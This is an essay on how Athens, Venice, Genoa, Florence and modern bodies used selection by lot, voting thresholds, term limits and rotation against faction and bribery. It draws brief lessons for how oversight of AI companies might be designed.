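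Athens already had one-year terms and selection by lot in the fifth century, but oligarchs still overthrew the democracy twice, in 411 and 404 BC. In 404, the Spartan commander Lysander had just won the war, and the Assembly voted under intimidation to hand power to a group known as the Thirty. They kept a Council of 500 and the other public offices, but controlled them by filling them from a thousand candidates of their own choosing. They went on to kill at least 1,500 people.

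The limits applied to offices, but Taylor points out that a man could also gain power by speaking in the Assembly, which required no office or scrutiny and had no end date. But she also cites work by Hansen showing that many of the men who proposed decrees appear in the record only once, so a few speakers probably did not monopolise the Assembly's business.

Historians can't isolate the effect of any one part of the system from the way the Athenians introduced it, and there is no matching city that had, for example, lots but no audits. The closest thing to a comparison is Taylor's study of where office-holders came from. Demes in or near the city had about 25 percent of the citizen population, judging by their quotas of councillors.

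| Office | How Athenians filled it | Holders traced | Share from in or near the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Vote | 111 | 37% |
| Treasurers of Athena and of the Other Gods | Lot | 250 | 27% |
| Secretary to the Council, before 363 BC | Vote | 63 | 38% |
| Secretary to the Council, after 363 BC | Lot | 32 | 16% |

Taylor concluded that elections favoured the well-connected men of the city and that the lot spread offices more evenly. This matters for corruption because members of a board are less likely to act as a faction if they don't come from the same circle. The secretaryship is the strongest evidence because the same office was filled first by election and later by lot. But at about the same time, the Athenians also lengthened the term from about a month to a year and opened the office, previously held by councillors, to the whole citizen body. The sample also includes only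 32 of the later secretaries.

Choosing the secretary by lot instead of by election may also have had a drawback. Aristotle says the Athenians used to elect the most distinguished and trustworthy men to the post, but he doesn't say whether the men later chosen by lot were any less honest.

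## Venice: the election of the doge and other limits on office-holders

Venice also combined lots, votes and short terms, but only among a small group of noble families. Their Great Council, which had about 480 members in the thirteenth century and later more than two thousand, filled most of the republic's offices, usually for short terms. The doge, the head of state, served for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles chose him in ten rounds.

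### Ten rounds of lots and votes

| Round | Method | Who comes out of it | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot among the Great Council | 30 men | – |
| 2 | Lot among the 30 | 9 men | – |
| 3 | Vote by the 9 | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot among the 40 | 12 men | – |
| 5 | Vote by the 12 | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot among the 25 | 9 men | – |
| 7 | Vote by the 9 | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot among the 45 | 11 men | – |
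| 9 | Vote by the 11 | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote by the 41 | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Electors had to be at least 30 years old. No family could have two men in the same group, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

A chronicle in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the election of 1268. In the first two rounds each man took a ball of wax, and those who found parchment marked "Lector" inside became electors. In the later draws an eleven-year-old child took a ball out of a hat for each man, and officials broke it open in front of him. The chronicle puts the threshold in round five at eight approvals, while modern accounts put it at nine.

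The election alternated between lots, which made the group smaller, and votes, which made it larger again. As in the Athenian courts, the lots kept bribers from knowing in advance whom to pay. The votes gave some weight to the nobles' opinions of the candidates, which a pure lottery would have ignored. Every vote but the last required a majority of about three-quarters, so a faction with a bare majority of the nine could not pick the next forty by itself.

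The two opening draws look redundant, since officials could have drawn nine men directly from the council. Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, suspect a practical reason, which is that 30 balls are much easier to mix properly than 480. They think the easiest way to cheat was through whoever drew the lots. By their account a noble did this at first, and from 1328 the job went to the first boy whom a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. But everyone knew the time and place, so a faction could have trained a boy and sent him there. (If the chronicle is right, Venice was already using a child in 1268.)

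### What a briber could expect

The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann worked out how hard it would be to fix such an election. They assumed only two factions, each with its own candidate, and no one changing sides. In their model, a faction with enough votes to meet the threshold fills the next group with as many of its own members as it can. If neither has enough, they share the next group in proportion to their numbers. The model ignores the rule about families.

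The outcome then depends almost entirely on the nine men left after the second draw. A faction with at least seven of them can fill the next group with its own supporters, and it keeps control until the end. If it has two or fewer, the other side has at least seven and is certain to win. With three, four, five or six of the nine, its chances of winning are about 20, 39, 61 and 80 percent.

If an attacker controls a share q of a large electorate, his chance of winning is therefore the sum, over every possible number i of his men among the nine, of

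aᵢ × (number of ways to choose i men from 9) × qⁱ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ⁱ

where aᵢ is the chance of winning from that position. With 30 percent of the electors, this comes to

0.2668 × 0.1955 + 0.1715 × 0.3929 + 0.0735 × 0.6071 + 0.0210 × 0.8045 + 0.0043 = 0.185

The last term is the chance of getting seven or more of the nine. The table compares the result with a simple majority vote and with a random ballot, in which each elector writes a name on a slip, and one slip drawn from an urn decides the election.

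| Share of electors the attacker controls | Simple majority | Venetian procedure | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 81.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% |

The Venetian procedure gives an attacker who controls a minority of the electors a better chance of winning than a simple majority vote does, but it does not guarantee victory to one who controls a majority. Corrupting just over half the electors is enough to be sure of winning under simple majority, whereas in Venice an attacker would have needed about 77 percent of them for a 90 percent chance.

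Whether that is a good trade depends on how many electors an attacker is likely to reach. Mowbray and Gollmann were thinking of computer networks, where one security flaw can give an attacker most of the machines at once. A shared pressure on an oversight body, such as a biased adviser, could likewise sway most of its members at once. But if the likely attacker is a determined minority, the lot gives it a chance at every election that it wouldn't otherwise have. A minority that kept its 30 percent through three elections would win at least one of them about 46 percent of the time.

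The later rounds helped the attacker. If the first nine men had chosen the doge themselves by simple majority, the attacker with 30 percent would have won only about 10 percent of the time. Mowbray and Gollmann found that each extra pair of rounds raises a minority's chances, but by less each time, so a twelve-round version would hardly differ from the actual one.

The extra rounds may still have protected Venice against a kind of bribery that the model leaves out. Once the nine men were known, someone could try to bribe them. He would have needed five of them if they had been choosing the doge by simple majority. Under the actual rules he needed seven, who then had to name forty men who would also stay loyal through three more draws. To manage that, he would have needed to have a large following already, or a great deal of money and little trouble keeping the bribes secret.

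The thresholds also made factions bargain. If neither side had seven of the nine, either could hold up the election, so they had to agree on the next group, and a faction that lost could still get something for its cooperation. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated that, with 480 electors, such a deadlock would happen more often than not once the smaller side had 138 supporters, or 29 percent.

They also asked how large a faction a self-interested noble would want to join if a winning doge divided a fixed reward among his supporters. Under simple majority, the best faction has barely more than half the votes, since any extra member only reduces the others' shares. Under the Venetian procedure, the best faction has 357 of the 480 electors, because adding members beyond a majority still improves its chance of winning. A doge who needed such a broad following would presumably find it harder to rule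 for a clique.

With more than two candidates, the procedure seems to have favoured whoever was slightly ahead. Mowbray and Gollmann gave each simulated noble a random list of ten preferred candidates and ran the election 10,000 times. One candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 of the runs, although the candidates' popularity differed only by chance.

Mowbray and Gollmann designed a simpler, seven-round version of the election that behaves almost identically. They suggest that the three extra rounds were partly "security theatre", a long public ritual in which the nobles showed each other that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result. Under the model's assumptions, those rounds would have had no other purpose.

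### How lots and high thresholds treat minorities

Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, studied a simpler procedure, in which electors drawn by lot from an assembly choose a winner by a large majority. She assumed two factions. If neither has that majority, they negotiate, and each faction's candidate wins with a probability equal to that faction's share of the electors.

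She proved that a minority large enough to possibly block the other side always has some chance of winning, but never more than its share of the whole assembly. A faction with 30 percent of the members therefore wins at most 30 percent of the time. Raising the threshold of electors' votes needed to win always brings its chance closer to that limit, which it reaches when the electors must be unanimous. Smaller groups of electors are better for very small minorities, but for larger minorities the best group size depends on the threshold.

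Her model also shows why a high threshold without a lot might encourage bribery. Suppose an assembly of 100 votes directly and needs 80 votes to decide. A faction of 19 can't block a decision and never wins. If it bribes two more members to join, it can block the other 79, and in the model it wins 21 percent of the time, so those two members are worth a lot of money to it. If the assembly instead draws ten electors by lot and requires eight of them to agree, the same two members raise the faction's chance only from about 10 percent to about 12 percent, which makes each bribe less valuable.

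This protection depends on drawing a small group. The Republic of Genoa, Venice's old rival, adopted a similar mixture of lots and votes in 1528, with bad results. Its nobles had long been split between old ruling families and families who had come to power later. The reformers abolished the distinction and sorted all the nobles into 28 clans, called *alberghi*, which were to share offices equally. Each year officials drew a council of 400 by lot, with 14 or 15 men from each clan. The council elected the doge and the eight governors by simple majority from a list produced by several rounds of lots and votes.

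Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, used the membership lists of 1528 to estimate the effect of these rules if everyone voted with his old faction. The old nobles made up 47 percent of the list, but the new nobles would have had at least a 95 percent chance of a majority in the council, which would have given them control of nearly every important election.

This happened mainly because the draw was so large. When officials draw 400 names from about 2,000, the result closely matches the whole list, so even a slim majority of the nobles almost always gets a majority of the seats. Without the clans, the new nobles would have had a majority about 91 percent of the time, and the clans raised that chance further. The old Spinola clan had 227 members and the Fornari, all new nobles, had 68, but they got about the same number of seats. In Venice, by contrast, a faction with 47 percent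 of the electors would have won the dogeship about 45 percent of the time, by Mowbray and Gollmann's formula.

Genoa also had several of these limits on tenure. The doge and the governors served for two years, and two of the eight governorships came up every six months. No clan that had supplied a governor in the previous three years could supply another. At the end of their terms, doges and governors faced a review of their conduct before they could move to another senior board. Because of the staggered terms, the new nobles had to win two councils in a row to hold all eight governorships, but they were very likely to win each one, so they still had at least a 91 percent chance of holding all eight. Rotation among clans therefore had little effect on which faction held office, though it changed which families did.

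The Genoese soon corrected this with an unwritten rule that the two factions would take turns at the dogeship and split the governorships equally. There was turmoil on the few occasions when someone ignored the rule. A reform in 1547 reduced the use of lots, and one in 1576 abolished the system of 28 clans. The 1528 rules did make the factions compromise from the start on most decisions other than elections, because these needed two-thirds of the council, which neither faction had any real chance of getting alone.

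Molinari's figures are estimates, since she could not calculate the exact probabilities, and they assume that factions voted as blocs. But they show a clear risk in choosing a large oversight body by lot. If the pool leans slightly one way, a fair draw will almost always produce a body that leans the same way, and if that body decides by simple majority, the larger side will control every decision.

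### Limits on the doge

A Venetian doge had far less power than his title and ceremonies suggested. He could do little without the councils around him, and strict laws kept him from making money out of his position. He also had to pay some state expenses himself, so some nobles may not have wanted the job.

Each doge swore an oath that set out what he could and could not do. *Long live the doge?* (Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon, 2020) traces the oath back to at least 1192. After 1249, officials reviewed and updated it whenever a doge died, and state inquisitors enforced it. Venice could therefore tighten the rules on the next doge in response to what the last one had done, while no doge was in office to object.

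Until Venice ended the practice in the eleventh century, a doge could appoint a co-ruler, who in effect became the next doge. According to Mowbray and Gollmann, seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from the previous doge's family, and in six of those cases a son followed his father. Only two of the 75 doges after 1268 did, and both were brothers of their predecessors. No doge had come from his predecessor's family for two centuries before 1268, so the ten-round election introduced that year can't have ended family succession, though it may have helped to keep it from returning.

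The Venetians never formally limited the doge's term, but they seem to have kept it short by electing old men. Doges after 1268 served a mean of 6.85 years, compared with 11.35 before. In the simple model, with the illustrative inputs used earlier, a corrupt person would hold the post about 11 percent of the time if terms were fixed at 6.85 years and about 17 percent if they were fixed at 11.35.

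Smith and his co-authors argue that the nobles deliberately elected old men as doge to keep reigns short. An earlier version of their paper, *Long Live the King?* (2018), points out that a powerful ruler may get round a legal limit on his term but can't escape death. Electors could choose a younger man when they wanted a longer reign, for example in wartime, though Smith and his co-authors found only weak statistical evidence that they did. Electing an old man also avoids a sharp last-term effect, because he doesn't know when his term will end. But the nobles may have preferred old men for other reasons, for example because they were experienced or because it was their turn after decades in lesser offices.

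It is also doubtful that the 1268 procedure caused the change. Merelo (2023), in *It's a Doge's Life*, used statistical tests to find when doges' terms became shorter, and the tests identified a break at 1329. This was just after the Serrata, or closing, a series of laws from 1297 onwards that largely restricted the Great Council to families that already belonged to it. The tests found no significant earlier break, including at 1172, when the council took over the choice of doge. The average for the earlier period also includes doges whom rivals murdered or deposed, so it is a poor guide to how long a doge could otherwise have expected to serve.

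An informal limit can also fail. In 1423 the electors chose Francesco Foscari, who was only about 50. He had 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth. People later claimed that his supporters had first voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to frighten other electors into backing Foscari, and had then switched to him. He stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge, before the nobles forced him to abdicate.

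### Short terms and the Council of Ten

Venice also set formal limits on many offices below the doge. In the late twelfth century it began to cap the terms of councillors and even minor clerks, and many office-holders had to wait some years before serving again. From 1273, it chose magistrates by a shorter version of the doge's election procedure, in which officials drew 40 men by lot, then drew nine of the 40, and six of the nine had to agree on a candidate. Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), a former Venetian possession, went further by limiting its head of state to a one-month term and barring him from returning to the post for two years.

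The best-known Venetian body with short terms was the Council of Ten. The nobles set it up in 1310, after a failed revolt, to deal with threats to the state. Its members served for one year and could not be re-elected immediately. The council also rotated duties among them, changing its treasurer every six months and its inquisitors every month. Rotating duties within a term shortens the time any one person controls the money or the investigations, without requiring more elections.

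The Ten could act against the doge. They had Doge Marino Falier beheaded in 1355 for plotting to make himself sole ruler, and they made Foscari step down in 1457. The doge served for life, but these judges left office within a year, so he could not count on keeping allies among them, and they had little time to use their powers for their own ends. But the Ten met largely in secret, and short terms did not limit what the council as a whole could do.

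Venice seems to have matched its checks to the office. It gave short terms to officials who could do harm quickly and in secret, and restrained the doge, who served for life, with an oath, councils and a court. Smith and his co-authors find it puzzling that the nobles did not give the doge a fixed term as well. The procurators of St Mark, who managed large charitable trusts, also served for life.

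### Did the procedure keep Venice stable?

Venice used the ten rounds for 529 years, and several scholars think they helped the republic last. Mowbray and Gollmann say the procedure's properties may have contributed to the republic's stability, and Molinari thinks the same of the protection it gave to minorities. Coggins and Perali (1998) show in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that, under certain conditions on voters' preferences, the last round's threshold of 25 out of 41 gives a single winner and avoids voting cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A doge elected this way would have no rival with a better claim.

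These arguments show that the procedure could have helped, but not that it did. Some of the most important changes came earlier. Puga and Trefler (2012), in *International trade and institutional change*, argue that long-distance trade enriched a large group of merchants, who used their influence to end the hereditary dogeship in 1032 and set up the Great Council in 1172. On this account, many rich Venetians already shared an interest in keeping the doge weak, and the 1268 procedure was one more way to do so.

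The nobles were also a closed group for most of the period. Of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 rules, 70 came from families that already sat in the Great Council in 1297. Over a third came from just 13 of the families that tradition counted as founders of the city. The lot spread power only among people who were already powerful. Merelo suggests that short reigns and a small circle of families together made waiting safer than a coup, because a family that lost one election could expect another in a few years.

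Genoa also used lots, votes and short terms, but its factions still fought, which suggests that lots and votes are not enough by themselves. Molinari, citing earlier work by Greif and Laitin, notes that Genoa's clans were more hostile to each other than Venice's. But Genoa's rules also shared power much less evenly, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Venice owed its stability to better rules or to calmer families.

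The rules probably lasted because the nobles were able and willing to enforce them, which would explain most of this evidence. Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that Venice's elections, term limits and oaths were self-enforcing because the nobles had good reasons to watch and restrain each other. A doge who broke his oath faced hundreds of men with money, ships and offices of their own, and he needed their cooperation to govern. If Hadshar's forecast is right, a principal with powerful AI systems could govern without such cooperation.

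## Florence and its modern counterparts: lots drawn from a screened pool

Many Italian republics chose magistrates by lot (Manin 2010, *The triumph of election*), and in Florence this was a key institution. From 1328 the Florentines filled their highest offices by drawing names from a list of citizens whom a commission had approved. In the fifteenth century the Medici family gained control of the government without formally abolishing the draw, largely by controlling which names went in.

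The Florentine executive had three parts. The Signoria, or governing committee, had eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice, who all served two months. Two advisory colleges worked with it, one of twelve men who served three months and one of sixteen who served four. The city therefore needed 150 men a year for these posts alone.

### From the list to the office

Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*, which accompanies a database of the Florentine records, and Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, describe much the same procedure:

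1. About every five years, the city held a scrutiny. Neighbourhoods and guilds (the trade associations to which every candidate had to belong) put forward names, and a commission voted on each man in secret. Following the historian Gene Brucker, Belloc and colleagues say that the commission consisted of the current holders of the three offices and 80 other prominent citizens, whom the office-holders chose.
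2. Officials put the approved names into bags. They used separate bags for different offices, districts and groups of guilds, so that each would get its share of seats, and one man's name could be in several. They kept the bags locked in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce.
3. When a term was about to end, officials took the chest to the government palace, where a notary drew names in front of the men then in office.
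4. The notary checked whether each man could serve. He passed over anyone who was dead, away from the city, too young or behind with his taxes. A man who had just held one of these offices had to wait a year before holding it again and four months before holding either of the others, and his relatives had to wait eight months. The notary kept drawing until he had filled every seat.

Florentines called a man "seen" if his name was drawn and "seated" if he took office. From 1393 to 1479, the records show 34,546 draws for 10,375 terms. Many of the men drawn were dead, because officials often merged old bags with new ones and left the old names in.

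The draw spread office fairly widely, though not evenly, among the city's leading families. Between 1393 and 1426, 387 families held at least one of these posts, and the most successful, the Ridolfi, held only 56 of the 3,574 terms. But 200 families held 87 percent of the terms.

Belloc and colleagues also tested whether office made men richer. Because rich or able men may have held office more often anyway, they compared men by how often their names had been drawn from the bags, which was largely a matter of luck. Men who had been luckier in the draw ranked no higher in wealth in the tax survey of 1427. This is unusually good evidence for a historical case, though the researchers measured wealth only by real estate, so they would have missed money that an official had spent or hidden. They also couldn't separate the effect of the lot from that of the two-month terms or the long waits between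 them.

Drawing lots also could not protect the city from interests that everyone in the pool shared. Belloc and colleagues cite work by Abramson that links manipulation of the currency's value in the fourteenth century to the export business of the guilds in government.

### How the Medici kept the draw and controlled the result

The screening was vulnerable from the start because the men in office chose most of the commission that approved their successors. In Athens, examiners questioned a man after the lot had picked him, so they had to reject him by name. A Florentine commission could leave a man's name out of the bags, and he might never learn why it wasn't drawn.

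The ruling group was already exploiting this before the Medici. From about 1387, it put the names of guildsmen it trusted into a special small bag, the *borsellino*, and drew three of the eight priors from it, half of the major guilds' six.

Guaranteeing the ruling group three seats could greatly increase its chance of a majority. Suppose that 30 percent of the men in the ordinary bags supported the group, and that the nine members of the Signoria decided by simple majority. The group would win a majority about 10 percent of the time if all nine seats were filled by fair draws, and about 58 percent if it were guaranteed three seats and the other six were drawn fairly.

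A financial crisis gave the Medici their opportunity. In the 1420s Florence fought expensive wars against Milan and Lucca and began to rely on voluntary loans from rich citizens. Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family bank, lent at least three times as much as the next largest lender. In 1433 a Signoria that included allies of the rival Albizzi family banished him. A year later, a Signoria drawn by lot included members close to the Medici. It took office on 1 September 1434 and summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission. On 29 September the commission recalled Cosimo, and it then exiled the leader of the Albizzi.

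The two-month term did not prevent this, since the new men needed only four weeks. Once they could banish their rivals and rewrite the lists, they did not need another lucky draw to keep power.

The old bags had worked rather like staggered terms. The notary drew from the oldest set first, and a new scrutiny did not cancel earlier approvals, so a faction that controlled one scrutiny still had to wait for the earlier names to run out. After the Medici ordered entirely new bags, the number of dead men's names drawn fell sharply because the lists were new.

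The Medici also made heavy use of officials called *accoppiatori*, who could choose in advance which candidates went into a draw. Florence had used them occasionally since the 1340s. Under the Medici, though not in every year, they did much more than fill the *borsellino*, and at times they in effect appointed the government "by hand", as the Florentines put it. Following the historian Nicolai Rubinstein, Belloc and colleagues add that the Medici put in the names of men who couldn't yet serve, often because they were too young, as a sign that they might belong to the elite later.

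None of this was obvious from the turnover of office-holders, and anyone who judged the system by that turnover might have thought it was improving. The Medici themselves seldom held office, and terms did not generally get longer. Offices were, if anything, slightly less concentrated than before, and 145 families that had held no office between 1393 and 1426 held about a fifth of the terms over the next thirty years.

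Belloc and colleagues tested whether each family's members had their names drawn unusually often. Among families whose allegiance historians know, three did before 1427, one allied with the Medici and two opposed to them. Between 1427 and 1456, all the families of known allegiance whose names were drawn unusually often were Medici allies. Outsiders could use the same test on any body drawn by lot if they had a record of both the draws and the people who were eligible.

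Holding office also became associated with wealth. Each extra term between 1457 and 1479 was associated with a position about 4.5 percentile points higher in the tax survey of 1480. Because the Medici were now influencing the draw, it no longer provides a clean test of whether office made people richer, so Belloc, Drago and Galbiati (2024), in *The Medici's quiet coup*, looked for evidence of how office-holders might have profited. They collected records of 159 voluntary loans to the city. The city at first paid lenders about the same interest whatever their faction, but after the Medici took control, it paid the family's supporters significantly more. They estimate that if abuse of office accounted for a third of the link between office and wealth, it cost the city between 2.75 and 10.6 percent of its direct taxes. They conclude that office had changed from a civic duty into a way of getting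 rich.

The constitution still looked respectable in 1439, five years after Cosimo's return, when Leonardo Bruni, the republic's chancellor, wrote a treatise praising it as a mixture of different forms of government (Sintomer, *Random Selection, Republican Self-Government, and Deliberative Democracy*, 2010). When the Florentines expelled the Medici in 1494, they set up a council of more than 3,000 men, which soon replaced the draw with elections. The Medici brought back the draw when they returned in 1512, and controlled it again.

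A company could repeat this pattern if it drew an AI oversight board by lot from a list that its own executives kept. Even if the draw were public and fair and the members changed every few months, the executives would still decide what sort of person served. It would be safer if several independent bodies contributed names, names stayed on the list for years, and outsiders could see who had been left off.

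### Italy's proposal to draw judicial councils by lot

Italy recently considered using lots against factions among its magistrates, a term that covers both judges and prosecutors. The High Council of the Judiciary (CSM) decides on their careers and discipline. Magistrates elect most of its members, and organised factions called *correnti* compete for the seats. Critics say the factions then trade promotions among their supporters. During the referendum campaign, the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, called the system "para-mafioso", according to Lifestyleblog's *Referendum 2026, vince il No* (2026).

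Parliament approved Nordio's constitutional reform on 30 October 2025. It would have permanently separated the careers of judges and prosecutors and given each group its own council. Two-thirds of the ordinary members of each council would have been magistrates drawn by lot from all the judges or all the prosecutors. The other third would have been law professors and experienced lawyers, also drawn by lot, but from a list that Parliament elected. Members would have served for four years and been excluded from the next draw. A new disciplinary court of fifteen judges, some of them also drawn by lot, would have taken over the council's disciplinary cases.

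No faction could have chosen which magistrates were in the first pool, so a faction with 30 percent of the judges could have expected about 30 percent of their seats, however well it organised. But members might still have followed their faction once they were on the council. The second pool was closer to the Florentine bags, because politicians would have chosen the names. The constitutional text did not say how long their list had to be, so if Parliament had listed eleven people for ten seats, the draw would have excluded only one of them.

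Opponents objected to this asymmetry because magistrates would have lost the right to choose their representatives while Parliament kept a say over its list. More broadly, according to LiveUniversity's *Referendum Giustizia 2026, vince il NO* (2026), they argued that the reform would weaken judicial independence and might bring prosecutors under political control. The national magistrates' association and most of the opposition parties campaigned against it. Supporters said it would make judges more impartial and stop magistrates from judging their own colleagues.

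Avvenire's *Referendum* (2026) reports that voters rejected the reform on 22 and 23 March 2026 by 53.74 to 46.26 percent, on a turnout of about 59 percent. The vote was on the whole package, and many voters also treated it as a verdict on the government, so the result doesn't show what Italians thought of selection by lot. In October 2026 magistrates were electing their next council in the usual way. The headline of il Giornale's *Voto al Csm, Magistratura indipendente rischia per il “no” al referendum* (2026) was about how one of the factions might fare.

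### Mexico's lots before a popular vote

Mexico uses a similar design, with an election after the draw. A constitutional amendment of September 2024 replaced the appointment of federal judges with popular elections, and the first took place on 1 June 2025. Voters chose all nine members of the Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges. The Senate had drawn lots to decide which of the lower posts to include.

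Lots also helped choose the candidates. The executive, the legislature and the judiciary each set up a five-person evaluation committee. For each Supreme Court post, a committee could list the ten applicants it rated best, and a public draw then cut the list to the number its branch could nominate. The draw stopped a committee from guaranteeing any one person a place on the ballot, but a committee could still list ten people who all shared its politics, and the president's party and its allies controlled both the executive and the legislature.

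The judiciary's committee stopped work in January 2025 during a legal dispute over the reform. The Senate then drew that branch's candidates by lot from applicants who met the formal requirements, without the committee first assessing who was most suitable. This kept the election on schedule but gave less assurance that the candidates were competent.

The vote after the draw gave organised groups another chance to influence the result. Only about 13 percent of voters took part, and many faced long ballots full of unfamiliar names. Printed guides telling people whom to choose circulated before the vote, and all nine winning Supreme Court candidates appeared on such guides. In a contest like that, a group that can mobilise a small share of the electorate may not need to control the draw.

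### Promotion boards in Spanish universities

Universities provide better evidence on what a draw can do, because economists can compare many similar decisions there. From 2002 to 2006, Spanish academics who wanted to become associate or full professors had to pass a national examination in their field. For each examination, officials drew seven judges by lot from the eligible professors in that field. Eligibility depended partly on their research record, so this pool was also screened.

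Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used these draws to measure favouritism. In most systems it is hard to tell whether a candidate succeeds because he knows the judges or because good candidates tend to know more people. Here, one of two equally well-connected candidates might by chance face a board of seven that included his doctoral supervisor, a co-author or a colleague, while the other did not. Candidates with such a close connection on the board were roughly 50 percent more likely to succeed.

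That result alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a supervisor may know things that the candidate's publications don't show. Zinovyeva and Bagues therefore compared what successful candidates published afterwards. Those with a close connection on the board later published less than the others, which suggests bias. Where the connection was weaker, the evidence fitted better with evaluators having useful information.

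The draw made it harder to arrange a friendly board in advance, but candidates' friends could still be drawn. If a candidate has close ties to 5 percent of the eligible professors, the chance that at least one of them is on a board of seven is about 30 percent. With ties to 20 percent, the chance is about 79 percent. The best-connected candidates therefore kept most of their advantage, though they could no longer be sure of having a friend on the board.

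Requiring evaluators to step aside when they have close ties to a candidate would deal with this more directly, much as the Venetians barred a nominee's relatives from voting on him. Some information would be lost, but the Spanish results suggest that the bias from close ties matters more. The rule also works only if someone knows about the ties. Co-authors and supervisors are on the public record, but a bribe or a private promise from the head of an AI company might not be.

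## Laboratory experiments on rotating officials

Nobody keeps a public record of bribes, so it is hard to tell from government data whether rotation reduces bribery. Governments also tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful, so any fall in bribery might have another cause. Economists have avoided both problems by having students play bribery games in a laboratory, where the researchers can see every bribe and change one rule at a time.

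*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) reported the first laboratory test of rotating officials, run at the University of Bonn. The German federal government had issued a directive in 1998 to rotate staff in sensitive posts. Abbink thought it far from obvious that this would work, because cities had bribed members of the International Olympic Committee over a single choice of venue, without expecting to deal with them again. In other experiments, anonymous strangers who met only once often repaid a favour even though they would have made more money by not doing so.

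### The bribery game

Eighteen people took part in each session, nine as firms and nine as officials. In each of 30 rounds, every firm dealt with one official as follows:

1. The firm decided whether to offer a bribe of one to nine talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost it a fee of 2 talers, even if the official refused.
2. The official accepted or refused. If she accepted, the firm paid the bribe and she received three times the amount.
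3. After each accepted bribe, the computer ran a lottery with a 0.3 percent chance of disqualifying both players. They then lost everything they had earned in the game and could not play on.
4. The official chose between two decisions. The honest one gave her and the firm 36 talers each. The corrupt one gave the firm 56 talers and the official only 30, and took 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the session.

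Suppose the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts. If she then makes the corrupt decision, both end the round with 48 talers. Together they are 24 talers better off than if both had been honest, and the other players are 48 talers worse off. But the official can earn more by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly. She then gets 54 talers and the firm gets 28, compared with the 36 it would have had if it had offered nothing.

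The firm therefore has to trust the official. The bribe and the fee cost it 8 talers, and a corrupt decision is worth 20, so the bribe pays only if the official returns the favour at least 40 percent of the time. The lottery adds a 0.3 percent chance of being disqualified and losing the whole session's earnings. That risk costs about 3 talers on average, which raises the break-even rate to about 55 percent. If everyone cared only about money and each round stood alone, the official would never return the favour and no firm would offer a bribe.

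The instructions used neutral language and did not mention bribery. Players earned an average of 35.61 Deutschmarks (about 18 euros) for an hour and a half, well above a student's usual wage in Bonn.

### Fixed pairs and changing pairs

In one version of the game, each firm dealt with the same official for all 30 rounds. In the other, which simulated rotation, the computer matched firms and officials at random in every round, and nobody knew whom they were matched with.

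| | Same pair throughout | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |
| Independent observations | 18 | 9 |

Rotation reduced the average bribe by 43.7 percent and the number of corrupt decisions by about two-thirds. Average earnings rose because the corrupt decisions had cost the other players more than they earned the briber and the official.

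The number of observations is small because players who meet influence each other, so their decisions can't be counted as independent observations. Each fixed pair played only with each other, so the 18 pairs count as 18 observations. In the rotating version, Abbink divided each of the three sessions into three groups of three firms and three officials, without telling the players, and matched them only within their group. He counted each group as one observation, which gives nine. Both differences were still larger than chance would easily produce, and the evidence was stronger for corrupt decisions than for bribes.

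Abbink did not assign students at random to the two versions, because he took the fixed-pair results from an earlier experiment he had run with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner. He used the same software and almost the same instructions, but the two groups of students may have differed in ways he couldn't see.

### Why changing partners discourages bribery

A lasting relationship lets each side reward the other for keeping its word. In a fixed pair where the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers every round and the official decides in its favour, she earns 48 talers a round. If she keeps one bribe but decides honestly, she gains 6 talers in that round, but the firm may stop paying, and she would then earn 12 talers less in every later round. When the pairs change every round, the firm she cheated can't punish her because it doesn't know when it is facing her again, and the next firm doesn't know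 what she did.

The last-term effect therefore also applies to how an official treats someone who bribes her. If she won't deal with a firm again, she has less reason to do the favour it paid for, and a firm that expects this has less reason to pay.

Abbink found that officials who received an offer made the corrupt decision less often when the pairs changed. This seemed to hold for both small and large bribes, though the evidence was weaker when he analysed them separately. Firms in fixed pairs offered on average 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 talers more in changing pairs. Some gap may have remained with changing pairs because firms used one official's behaviour to guess how the next would act. Officials were about as likely to refuse a bribe of a given size whether or not the pairs changed.

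Bribery continued even though every rotating player was dealing with a stranger. Some officials still returned the favour, much as earlier experiments on one-off meetings would suggest. Harm to other people doesn't seem to have restrained them much either. In the earlier experiment with Irlenbusch and Renner, players behaved almost the same whether or not the corrupt decision took money from other participants.

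### Other countries and other rules

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, compared fixed and changing pairs of firms and officials in both countries. In changing pairs, officials in both countries returned the favour less often and more often kept the bribe without doing so. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes. The fall among Chinese firms was not statistically significant.

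Rotation might therefore discourage officials from keeping their side of a deal without discouraging firms from trying to make one. That would still reduce corrupt decisions, but firms would continue to pay bribes and officials would continue to pocket them. Bühren discusses norms of trust and reciprocity as an explanation for the difference between the countries, but that difference is not firmly established, because a statistically insignificant result may only mean that the effect was too small for the sample to detect.

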